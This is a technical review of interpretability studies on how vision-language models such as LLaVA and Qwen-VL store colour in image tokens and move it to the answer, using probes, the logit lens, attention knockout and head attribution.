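Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, examined how individual units in CLIP ViT-L/14 respond to colour. They made 500 images containing one to five simple shapes and recorded 24,576 MLP outputs, 1,024 from each layer of the encoder. For each unit, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features appeared: five shapes, six colours and five positions. If $a_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total count, the unit's entropy is

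$$E = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i \log a_i$$

Low entropy means that a few features dominate, but even low-entropy units often combined several. One unit in layer 16 responded to squares, circles and the colour pink, and one in layer 18 responded to pink and black shapes.

The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it causes mistakes in binding, or keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object. As evidence, they found that features sharing more units were also closer together in the encoder's final embedding, and that a simple classifier confused them more often. They describe this correlation as weak.

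The choice of units is also a problem. The 1,024 outputs of an MLP are the coordinates of the vector it adds to the residual stream, and a colour need not line up with any single coordinate. A linear probe uses a weighted combination of coordinates, so it can recover brown even if every coordinate also responds to shape. The whole vector can therefore record the colour clearly even when individual units respond to both colour and shape.

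### From the encoder through the projector

Training a VLM can change its encoder. Chen and colleagues compared encoders before and after this training, again with greyscale images. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, the probe's colour accuracy fell moderately and object recognition fell much further. PaliGemma's encoder stayed close to the original.

Much of the information that seemed lost in probes of the trained encoders of Molmo and mPLUG-Owl was readable again later in the models. In Molmo, colour accuracy was back near its original level by the first layer of the language model. In mPLUG-Owl, object recognition recovered mostly in the module that connects the encoder to the language model. The encoders' patch vectors must therefore still have contained this information, but either the probe could not read it in that form or averaging the patches had hidden it. The experiment tested the usual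 colours of objects, and Chen and colleagues did not repeat it for visible colour.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found a similar difference in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which uses a fine-tuned version of the encoder SigLIP. They tested six tasks that involve outlining objects or matching points between images, none of which measured colour. The original SigLIP did better on all six than the fine-tuned encoder and projector together. On one outlining task, it scored 59.1 for overlap with the correct regions, against 51.1 for the fine-tuned encoder and projector. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause, since the original encoder's vectors had not passed through a projector.

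### Reading colour inside the language model

The logit lens is a direct way to look for colour words in image tokens. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs with fairly large objects. At the best layer for each image, the top word named the object on 23.7% of its patches. This layer was around 26 on average, quite late in the model. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. Choosing the best layer separately for each image inflates both figures somewhat. The lens also returned details such as "diam" and "cross" on a sweater with a diamond pattern, so the tokens record more than the type of object.

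The logit lens can miss information because it shows which word is likely to come next, which may differ from what a token represents. For one image token, Krojer and colleagues' lens gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato", presumably because of the phrase "couch potato". Similarly, for a token that records brown, the logit lens might give a word that often follows "brown".

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing colour words only with each other. For each image token inside the object's outline, the method ranks the whole vocabulary with the logit lens and computes the share of other colour words that rank below the correct one. If the correct word, "brown", ranks 5,000th but nine of the ten other colour words rank lower, the score is 0.9. A small classifier then combines the scores from all layers to decide whether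 the object has that colour.

They tested the method on everyday photographs with LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a colour that is present higher than one that is absent (0.5 is chance).

| Method | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank among colour words | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe on the image tokens | 0.93 | 0.92 |
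| Highest logit-lens probability of the colour word | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The top and bottom rows both use the logit lens. A colour word can have a very low probability at an image token and still rank above the other colours, which helps explain why Neo and colleagues found the right object word on so few patches. Some of the accuracy may come from recognising objects with typical colours, because the photographs were not recoloured.

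Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer and found no single layer at which the evidence appeared. In Qwen2.5-VL, material was already readable in early layers, whereas the readability of colour rose sharply near the end. The colour must have been in the earlier image tokens too, so the late rise shows it being converted into a form that the output vocabulary can express.

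Liu, Kamath and colleagues looked instead at value vectors, which an attention head's matrix $V$ produces from each token. In LLaVA-OneVision, these vectors outlined objects more and more accurately up to layers 14 and 15, then much less accurately. The image tokens may still hold the information in later layers, because a value vector contains only the part of a token that its head extracts.

### The object's own patches and their neighbours

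To find out where in the image the information is stored, Neo and colleagues ablated selected image tokens before they entered LLaVA-1.5's language model, replacing each with the average image token from 50,000 other photographs. They then tested whether the model could still identify a small object in three tasks: describing the image, answering whether the object was there, and answering an open question such as "What is on the bed?". The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

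| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's patches | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's patches and immediate neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Most influential patches by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Patches with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

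Tokens with unusually large vectors are often background patches, which store information about the whole image, according to earlier research. Removing them had little effect, so LLaVA does not seem to depend on them to identify an object. Most of the information about the object was in its own patches and the ones next to them. The model still answered two thirds of the open questions correctly without the object's own patches, which suggests that the encoder had copied much of this information to neighbouring patches.

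This evidence favours a local account partly because of how the experiment was designed. Neo and colleagues kept only images where the model failed to name the object once noise covered it, which excludes objects the model could identify from the rest of the scene. Their random patches were also scattered, whereas a connected block elsewhere in the image would have matched the object's region more closely. They also tested object names rather than colours. The dog's colour may be recorded in the same place, but showing this would require ablating the dog's patches and asking about its colour.

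Information can also be redundant within an object. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) randomly removed 75% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and accuracy on questions about whether an object was present fell by only about 3%. A quarter of a large dog's patches would usually remain, and any of them might show that it is brown. The drop may also be small because the models can guess many of the answers, as the title suggests.

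Some spreading is visible in the encoder. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues noticed that units responding to a shape or colour were often active outside the object's patches, which they attribute to attention mixing the patches. Visual information also spreads to the text within the language model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* reports that accuracy stayed at 81.9% or higher on every task when the image was replaced with noise but the text-token states were kept from a run with the original image.

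### Lost information and unused information

The encoder or projector may discard details that the language model needs. In LLaVA-1.5, each patch covers 14 by 14 pixels, so an object smaller than a patch shares its vector with its surroundings. The encoder and projector seem to preserve the main visual properties of larger objects.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested what image tokens record by redrawing images from the final-layer image tokens of Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3.5-4B. They kept each VLM frozen and trained a connecting network and an image generator on ordinary photographs. Then they gave the VLMs pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. All three models had near-zero accuracy on questions about these pictures, but between 93.4% and 97.8% of the redrawn animals had the unusual number of legs. The generator's training data included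 no such animals, so the number must have come from the image tokens.

No later layer reads the final-layer image tokens, so they can't affect the answer. But each stage depends only on the previous one, so the earlier image tokens, which the text positions do read, must also have contained the number of legs. The evidence for colour is weaker. The redrawn animals in the published examples keep their main colours, but the researchers report scores only for leg count, and a generator could fill in a typical colour on its own. Fine texture was mostly missing from the redrawn images, although the generator may be the cause.

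Veikherman and colleagues estimate how often a wrong answer to a question about colour, material or shape occurs despite the evidence being present. Their method found evidence for both the object and the correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Because the method makes mistakes, they also derive a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the evidence present, $m$ the share in which the method finds none, and $q$ the share in which it finds none after the researchers add noise to the object. If the method reports missing evidence at least as reliably when the evidence is truly absent as it does after noise, then

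$$m \geq (1-\mu)\,q \quad\text{and so}\quad \mu \geq 1 - \frac{m}{q}$$

This gives a lower bound of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The assumption may not hold for colour, because noise hides the object's identity along with its colour. If the encoder had lost only the colour, the method might still infer the object's usual colour from its type, as the greyscale probes did. It would then detect evidence that was not there, and the true share could be below these bounds.

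Their method also has an easier task than the model, because it receives the object's outline and the correct colour and only has to check whether they match. If a VLM answers "white" for the brown dog because it used the cat's patches, this counts as a failure to use the evidence, even though the VLM identified the colour of those patches correctly.

At least some of this evidence seems to have been usable. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every text token to the object's region in all layers. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where their method had found evidence, compared with 12% of the other errors. Where evidence had been found but the error remained, the extra attention may have been too crude, or the model may have failed at a later step.

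## The route from image to answer across the layers

Veikherman and colleagues strengthened attention to an object's region in all layers at once, so their result doesn't show in which layers colour information moves out of the image tokens, or which tokens receive it first. In a LLaVA-type model, this information can reach the last token by two routes. The last token can attend directly to the object's image tokens, or the question tokens can attend to them first and pass the information on. Researchers often try to distinguish these routes with attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions in chosen layers.

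### How attention knockout works

Geva and colleagues introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how language models recall facts. To stop a set of target positions $\mathcal{T}$ from reading a set of source positions $\mathcal{S}$, the researcher adds a mask $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(q_t \cdot k_s + M_{t,s}\right), \qquad M_{t,s} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } t \in \mathcal{T} \text{ and } s \in \mathcal{S} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

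Here $q_t$ is the query at position $t$ and $k_s$ is the key at position $s$. Because $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the blocked positions get no weight. The researcher applies the mask to every head in a window of layers, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares the answer's probability before ($p_1$) and after ($p_2$):

$$\text{change} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

If the probability of "brown" falls from 0.80 to 0.56, the change is −30%, although "brown" is still the model's answer.

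After a knockout, the remaining attention weights must still sum to one, so the unblocked positions gain influence. In the earlier example, a head puts 0.7 of its attention on the dog, 0.1 on the cat and 0.2 elsewhere. Blocking the dog's patches raises the cat's share to 0.33. The fall in the probability of "brown" therefore reflects both the loss of evidence for "brown" and the stronger evidence for "white".

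### Blocking connections in LLaVA

Zhi Zhang and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied knockout to both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and to two later models, Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B and LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B. They took six types of question from GQA:

| Type | Example | Answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | wood | 1,000 |
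| Choosing a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | bed | 1,000 |
| Choosing a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | right | 964 |
| Comparing attributes | What is common to the bike and the dog? | color | 570 |
| Combining two conditions | Are there either women or men that are running? | no | 991 |
| Querying an attribute | In which part of the image is the dog? | left | 1,000 |

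They chose question types that LLaVA-1.5-13B answers with more than 80% accuracy, and analysed only questions that the model under study got right. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They blocked nine layers at a time, centring the window on each layer in turn.

| Blocked connection | Where it mattered | Fall in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | layers 0–4 | about 60% on average |
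| Image to question | around layer 10 | about 21% on average for four types, less for comparing attributes and combining conditions |
| Question to last token | middle layers | up to about 30% for choosing an attribute, less for the other types |
| Image to last token | almost nowhere | slight for querying an attribute, negligible for most types |
| Last token to itself | nowhere | negligible |

The results suggest that visual information moves into the question tokens in the lower layers and from them to the last token in the middle layers. The layer numbers are approximate because a window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. Zhang and colleagues also tried windows of 1 to 15 layers and found the same order, although the two drops merged when the window was wide.

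The second half of the network seems to make little use of the image. When the researchers removed the image tokens from the final 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, accuracy on six datasets did not fall and inference took about 40% less time. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports a similar route in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model from another family, when it answers questions about video with sound. Blocking video and audio from the question in the middle layers caused large drops, while blocking them from the last token changed almost nothing.

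### The whole image and the object's region

To separate the two drops, Zhang and colleagues divided the patches into those that overlap an object mentioned in the question and all the others. Blocking the question from the other patches caused most of the early drop, while blocking it from the object's patches caused most of the drop around layer 10. They conclude that the model first transfers general information about the whole image and then specific information about the relevant objects.

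The order of the steps is better supported than the account of what information moves at each one. Knockout shows which patches the question tokens need to read, but not what information they take from those patches. Patches outside the object usually outnumber those on it, so blocking them removes more of the input. They may also hold information about the object, since Neo and colleagues found that an object's neighbouring patches help identify it.

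The early stage also varies between models. It was much weaker in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, blocking the whole image from the question produced only one visible drop, but blocking the object's patches and the other patches separately still showed that the other patches mattered in earlier layers than the object's.

### Attribute questions on their own

The three types of attribute question gave different results, and none of them asks openly for a colour.

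Zhang and colleagues found that when a question offers two options, the last token depends mainly on the positions of those options. Blocking its access to the correct option lowered the probability of the correct answer, while blocking its access to the wrong option raised it. Around layer 10, the correct option also took in much more image information than the wrong one. For "Is the dog brown or white?", the model may therefore compare each colour word with the image and then copy the one that fits. It can't answer "What is the color of the dog?" this way, because that question contains no colour word.

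The comparison questions ask which property two objects share, so the answer is a property such as "color" rather than a value such as "brown". The image region mattered less in the second stage for these questions, possibly because the model has to consider two objects and several properties.

The querying questions are open, but they all ask about position, because LLaVA-1.5-13B answered only 71.2% of GQA's open attribute questions correctly overall. Results on the querying questions are therefore weak evidence about how the model names a colour. They also show a slight direct flow from the image to the last token, so a direct route might matter more for colour than the average over the six question types suggests.

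### When the answer appears

The logit lens also shows roughly at which layer the answer emerges. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the correct answer at the last token rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, depending on the type of question. The answer first appeared in lower case, such as "brown", and after about layer 20 the capitalised form, "Brown", gradually replaced it. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B went directly to the capitalised word.

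Zhang and colleagues also gave Vicuna-13B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B, detailed captions in place of images. Information again moved from the question to the last token mainly in the middle layers, so LLaVA may have inherited this step from its language model. However, information also moved directly from the captions to the last token in lower layers, while hardly any did from the image tokens.

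### What the question tokens store

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer answers. They gave the prompt "describe the image" to InternVL2-76B, an 80-layer model, with about 80 photographs, and repeated the analysis on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the larger model, the words of the prompt made up less than 5% of the input tokens but received over 60% of the attention from the generated text.

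To test whether the prompt tokens held information about the image, the researchers blocked the generated tokens from accessing the image in every layer. GPT-4 then listed the objects in the original and new descriptions and computed an F1 score, which combines the share of original objects that survived with the share of new objects that were in the original. The score was 0.4. The model still identified prominent objects, so the prompt tokens must have stored some visual information. But it lost many details and invented others, in one example describing a marine's white cap as black.

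Blocking attention from the prompt tokens to the image tokens instead reduced F1 to zero, even though the generated tokens could still attend to every image token. In the published examples, the model's output consisted of repeated apologies or statements that it had no access to an image. Besides storing a summary of the image, the prompt tokens may therefore carry the signal that there is an image to describe, and without that signal the model might not use the image tokens at all.

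The text's attention to the image mattered most in the middle layers. When text could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40 of InternVL2, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81. That is close to the practical maximum, which is below 1 because GPT-4 matches objects imperfectly. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corresponding range was layers 4 to 20 of 32, a larger share of the model's layers.

### How the model retrieves details

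Kaduri and colleagues then examined 231 objects that InternVL2 normally mentioned but left out when its generated tokens could not attend to the image. Attention from the words for such an object peaked on the object, or within one token of it, 72.8% of the time in layers 30 to 40, compared with 9.7% in the first ten layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the same pattern, with a maximum of about 60% between layers 16 and 24.

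The researchers conclude that models retrieve fine details and visual attributes directly from the relevant image patches. Their evidence is weaker for attributes than for objects, because GPT-4 ignored colours when it compared descriptions. Also, an attention head that attends to a dog while the model writes "brown dog" might be retrieving the dog's identity rather than its colour.

Another experiment tested colour using yes/no questions from the MME benchmark. InternVL2 first processed each image once with the prompt "describe the image". The researchers kept only the internal vectors of the prompt tokens and of the image tokens that received the most attention, then asked the colour questions.

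| Available to the follow-up questions | Colour accuracy | Images with all colour answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| The full image, with each question asked separately | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| Prompt tokens and 5% of image tokens | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Prompt tokens and 2% of image tokens | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Prompt tokens only | 46.7% | 3.3% |
| 2% of image tokens only | 50.0% | 10.0% |

With the prompt tokens alone, accuracy was near chance, so the summary in "describe the image" evidently contained little colour information that the model could use later. This doesn't conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, because a general prompt doesn't indicate that one animal's colour will be needed, while the tokens of a question about the dog can collect exactly the information needed to answer it.

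### Attention as the answer unfolds

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, asked when a model needs the image during an answer. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, so their results show at which words the models attend to the image, not in which layers. In their main task, two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL had to name the fruit in a photograph and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the number. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the order of the peaks also reversed.

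They then blocked access to the image just as the model was about to name the fruit. In one version only the current token lost access, and in the other every token after the image did, which also removed any visual information that the text had collected.

| Model | Fruit named correctly, no blocking | Current token blocked | All tokens after the image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1% | 6.4% | 31.1% |
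| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9% | 33.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% |

Blocking the image during the preceding words, "The fruit in the image is", did not reduce accuracy. In both 7B models, the broader block reduced accuracy by a further 18 percentage points, so naming the fruit seems to depend on both information read directly from the image and information stored in the text.

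The smallest model was more accurate under the broader block, which would be odd if accuracy measured only how much information got through. Gupta and colleagues explain this by the kinds of wrong answers the model gave. With only the current token blocked, it more often answered that there was no fruit or repeated a word from the puzzle, such as "money". LLaVA-OneVision-7B tended to guess "banana" or "apple", which was sometimes right. Accuracy after a knockout therefore also depends on what the model guesses without the visual information. For example, a model that can't use the image of a dog might still answer "brown" because many dogs are brown.

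These attention patterns suggested a way to improve answers without retraining. If the image receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention, multiplying its weights by $\beta$ and rescaling all weights to sum to one gives it a share of

$$\alpha' = \frac{\beta\alpha}{1 - \alpha + \beta\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 20$, the image's share rises to about 0.51. Gupta and colleagues tested this on images with captions that misstate a spatial relation. The model had to report both the relation in the image and the one in the caption. They boosted the image at the first word of the image's relation and the caption at the first word of the caption's relation. The proportion of fully correct answers rose from 21.3% to 49.8% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 28.5% to 37.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and from 50.7% to 53.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

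Boosting the image throughout the answer instead lowered the scores to 8.6%, 16.5% and 16.1%. Both 7B models became less accurate even on the image's own relation. More attention to the image helps only at the right moment, which the researchers could identify here because the answer format was fixed. They did not test colour questions.

### The dog's colour, layer by layer

The table applies the findings for LLaVA-1.5-13B to the question "What is the color of the dog?". The middle column contains measurements on the GQA questions, and the last column contains inferences.

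| Layers, out of 40 | Measured | Inferred for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | The question tokens need the image, mostly the patches outside the relevant objects. | They take in the general scene, including the cat. |
| Around 10 | The question tokens need the patches of the relevant objects. | They take in "brown" from the dog's patches. |
| Middle layers | The last token needs the question tokens. | It reads "brown" from them. |
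| Around 20 | The lower-case answer becomes likely at the last token. | "brown" overtakes "white". |
| After 20 | The capitalised answer replaces it. | "brown" becomes "Brown". |

"Color" comes before "dog" in the question, and no position can use information from later ones. The token "color" therefore can't hold the colour of the dog specifically; it could at most hold the colours of both animals. Only "dog" and the tokens after it can combine the requested property with the right animal.

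The second and third inferences are the least certain because they depend on the colour itself moving to the question around layer 10. The last token might instead get it directly from the dog's patches.

### What knockout can miss

Blocking one connection in one window of layers may change nothing, because the information can take other routes. It may already have crossed in an earlier layer, as Geva and colleagues point out, or it may cross in a later one. Other tokens can also pass it on. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), blocking the answer position from attending to the question in every layer reduced accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%, and the researchers explain that intermediate tokens could still relay the question's content.

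A more serious problem is that knockout can miss the route a model normally uses. Salazar and colleagues, in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used activation patching to see which route Qwen3-VL-4B takes in a normal run. When the model named an object in answer to an open question, it read the image tokens directly, and swapping the text tokens had almost no effect. When they blocked this direct route, the model still named the object by using the text tokens, so knockout alone would have suggested that the direct route was unimportant.

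The order of the tokens explains part of this result. Blocking the last token's attention can't change any earlier position, so the question tokens contain the same information with or without the block. They must already have contained a copy of the object's identity that the last token could use but normally didn't.

Backup heads in language models compensate in a similar way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same behaviour in whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds it widespread but imperfect. Salazar and colleagues found a stronger version, in which the model could still do the task despite the block.

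The normal route also depends on the task and the prompt. Qwen3-VL-4B used the text tokens for spatial relations, and relied on them more for naming objects when the prompt listed the possible answers. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types offer a choice, which may explain why they found so little direct reading. An open colour question resembles object naming in format, but the model must also find the right animal first, so neither result shows which route it takes.

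Knockout can also exaggerate a connection's importance, because it may disrupt later layers as noise would. The 60% drop in layers 0 to 4 could partly reflect this disruption.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested both routes on colour questions. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to choose from five options the colour of an object that the question identified by its relation to another. Blocking the answer tokens from reading the image reduced accuracy only slightly as long as the question tokens could read it. When the question tokens could not read it either, the same block reduced accuracy from the start of the answer. The model can therefore get the colour through the question tokens, but its answer tokens can also get it directly from the image when the question tokens have not. The model reasoned step by step before answering,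 which gave it many more chances to read the image than a one-word reply would.

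## The attention heads that fetch the colour

Attention knockout shows which token positions need to exchange information, but it blocks every head in several layers at once. Yu and Ananiadou looked for the individual heads in LLaVA that bring a colour word to the last token, and proposed an explanation of how these heads find the right animal.

They took 1,000 photographs of animals from COCO, a large collection of everyday images, and asked LLaVA "What is the color of [A]?", where [A] was the animal in the photograph. For comparison, they replaced each photograph with a short sentence, such as "Dog is brown", and asked Vicuna, LLaVA's language model before its training on images, the same question. The question and answer are the same in both versions, but LLaVA gets the colour from image patches and Vicuna gets it from a word.

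### Scoring a head by its effect on the answer

Yu and Ananiadou score each head by how much its output at the last token, $o_{j,T}^l$, raises the log probability of the correct colour word $b$ when added to the residual stream $h_T^{l-1}$:

$$S_j^l = \log p\left(b \mid h_T^{l-1} + o_{j,T}^l\right) - \log p\left(b \mid h_T^{l-1}\right)$$

Both probabilities come from the logit lens. Suppose "brown" has a probability of 0.02 before the layer and 0.30 after adding the head's output. The score is then $\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.02 = \ln 15$, or about 2.7.

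The formula also works for a single position within a head. The researcher replaces the head's output with the part that comes from position $p$, which is $\alpha_{j,T,p}^l\, O_j^l V_j^l h_p^{l-1}$. Repeating this for every image token produces a heat map showing which patches raised "brown" most. All the vectors come from one run of the model, whereas blocking each of the 576 patches in turn would take 577 runs.

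However, the score measures only a head's direct effect on the output word. A head that moves information about the question's subject, such as a dog, to the last token could be essential to the answer and still score zero. Unlike a logit difference, the score also rises when a head raises the logits of all colour words equally. Finally, the score depends on how likely the answer already is. The same increase in the logit of "brown" that takes its probability from 0.02 to 0.30 would take it from 0.30 to 0.90, for a score of only $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Late heads can therefore score lower than earlier ones that contribute just as much.

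### How the heads might find the right colour

Yu and Ananiadou propose that LLaVA answers the question about the dog in four steps:

1. The image tokens on the dog enter the language model with information about both the animal and its colour.
2. In the early layers, the last token takes in from the question that it is about a dog.
3. In deeper layers, the query-key match of certain heads compares this with the animal in each patch, so the dog's patches receive more attention.
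4. The value-output map of these heads turns the dog's patches into vectors that favour "brown".

In Vicuna, the word "brown" has the same role as the dog's image patches. Because it comes after "Dog" in the sentence, the early layers can add the animal's identity to its representation, and the heads can then find it by matching on "dog".

To test these steps, the researchers examined the highest-scoring heads and the positions that contributed most to their scores. In the text prompts, the top position was almost always the colour word, which accounted for 99.82% of the total rise in log probability. In the heat maps they checked for 200 image examples, the largest rises were on the animals, such as on the dog's head in the photograph with the brown dog. They then analysed the 20 image patches with the largest rises.

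Many of their results are mean reciprocal ranks. If the correct word ranks $r$-th in the vocabulary, its reciprocal rank is $1/r$, so first place gives 1 and tenth place gives 0.1.

| Measurement | Vicuna, colour word | LLaVA, top 20 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank of the correct colour in the vectors the heads copy | 0.463 | 0.719 |
| The same for a random colour | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Reciprocal rank of the correct animal in the tokens the heads read | 0.756 | 0.318 |
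| The same for another animal | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Attention when the question is about the correct animal | 0.768 | 0.807 |
| Attention when the question is about another animal | 0.279 | 0.564 |
| Logit difference between the correct colour and a random one | 2.56 | 0.09 |

The top rows support the fourth step, because the vectors the heads copy rank the correct colour near the top of the whole vocabulary. The animal rows and the attention rows support the third step, because the tokens contain the animal's identity and the heads attend to them less when the question is about a different animal.

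For the first step, Yu and Ananiadou compared the image tokens with the model's word vectors before the first layer. At the top 20 patches, the correct colour had a reciprocal rank of 0.455, against 0.013 for a random colour. The correct animal scored lower, at 0.076, but still far above another animal, at 0.0003. At a random position, the correct colour scored 0.003 and the correct animal 0.004. The colour can therefore be read from certain patches before the language model has processed them.

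### Weak points in the evidence

The researchers chose the 20 patches for raising the probability of the correct colour, so the vectors copied from such patches will tend to favour that colour almost by definition. The 0.719 therefore partly reflects this selection. The figures for the animal are more independent of it, because the selection didn't favour patches where the word "dog" ranks highly.

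The logit difference of 0.09 looks hard to reconcile with a reciprocal rank of 0.719, but a rank depends only on the order of the words, whereas a logit difference also depends on the length of the vector. The part of a head's output that comes from one position is proportional to its attention weight:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{brown}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{white}) = \alpha\,(e_{\text{brown}} - e_{\text{white}}) \cdot OVh$$

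Here $e$ is a word's row in the unembedding matrix. In the text prompts, a single word receives an attention weight of 0.768. In the images, 20 patches share a total weight of 0.807, or about 0.04 each. A patch that encoded brown as strongly as the word "brown" does would therefore give a logit difference of about $2.56 \times 0.04 / 0.768 = 0.13$.

Yu and Ananiadou do not specify whether 0.09 is the average for a single patch or the total for all 20 patches, and the strength of their case for the fourth step depends on which it is. If it is the average, the patches encode colour about two thirds as strongly as the word, and 20 of them together would add about 1.8. If it is the total, the heads hardly distinguish the correct colour from a random one, because a difference of 0.09 makes the correct colour only 9% more likely relative to the random one.

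The attention results leave a similar doubt about the third step. When the question was about another animal, the 20 patches still received 70% as much attention (0.564, down from 0.807), while the colour word in the text prompts received only 36% as much. A matching question raised the odds of attending to the patches rather than to anything else from 1.3 to 4.2, a factor of about 3.2, compared with nearly 9 for the colour word in text.

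Suppose the factor of 3.2 also applied to a photograph of a brown dog and a white cat whose patches would otherwise attract equal attention. When asked about the dog, the heads would give it about three quarters of their attention to the two animals, and add about three times as much support for "brown" as for "white". This might be enough for the right answer, but it suggests that the heads attend to an animal's patches partly because the animal is prominent in the picture, regardless of the question. Yu and Ananiadou did not directly test the choice between two animals, because they changed the animal in the question without requiring the new one to be in the photograph.

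Most of this evidence is also correlational. The researchers changed the input question, but they did not ablate the high-scoring heads or patch their outputs to see whether the answer changed, so their results do not establish that LLaVA needs these heads. The results are compatible with the proposed mechanism, and they conflict with the view of Golovanevsky and colleagues that LLaVA's heads do not connect words to image regions.

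Yu and Ananiadou used their method to build a tool that displays the heat map for any image and question, but the same limit applies to it. When they asked about a dog, the average attention of all heads was higher on a pillow than on the dog, while their score highlighted the dog. In another example, LLaVA wrongly answered "Red" when asked for the colour of the left bottle. The heat map highlighted the bottom of that bottle, so they conclude that LLaVA had found the right bottle but used too few of its patches. The map makes it less likely that LLaVA confused left and right. They could have tested whether it used too few patches by increasing attention to the bottle's other patches and checking whether the answer improved.

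### Do text and image questions use the same heads?

Eight of the ten highest-scoring heads were the same when LLaVA answered from sentences and from images. Vicuna and LLaVA also shared eight of their top ten heads on the text questions. Two random sets of ten from LLaVA's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The main difference between LLaVA's text and image answers was in head 6 of layer 19, which accounted for 6.2% of the total importance for text and 19.4% for images.

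Yu and Ananiadou conclude that training on images strengthened an ability that Vicuna's heads already had. The overlap is good evidence that LLaVA reuses existing heads, but the evidence that training strengthened them is weaker, because the rise from 6.2% to 19.4% is a difference between two kinds of input, both given to the trained model. The head might have been just as important for image tokens before the language model was trained on images.

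In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They compared text and image versions of five tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks were counting objects, arithmetic, recalling facts about people and landmarks, judging the mood of a scene, and naming a colour. The colour question was "What is the color of the third object from the left?", and the model received either a computer-generated picture of four simple objects or a sentence listing their colours in order.

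For each version, they looked for a circuit, the set of components that together cause the behaviour. They used gradients to approximate the effect of patching each attention head and MLP neuron at each position. They ranked the components by this effect and kept the smallest top-ranked set that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance when all other activations were replaced with those from a prompt with a different answer. On average, the circuits contained 7% of all components for text and 15% for images.

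To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$, they divided the number of components that both contain by the number that either contains, and corrected for the overlap expected by chance:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

The text and image circuits overlapped by only 18% on average. The researchers also swapped parts between the circuits, for example by using the text circuit's components at the question tokens in the image circuit.

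| Positions | Overlap | Effect of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | almost none | as harmful as using random components |
| The question | 12% | little change |
| The last token | 38% | little change |

Different components therefore seem to do much the same job at the question and the last token. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as a form of redundancy.

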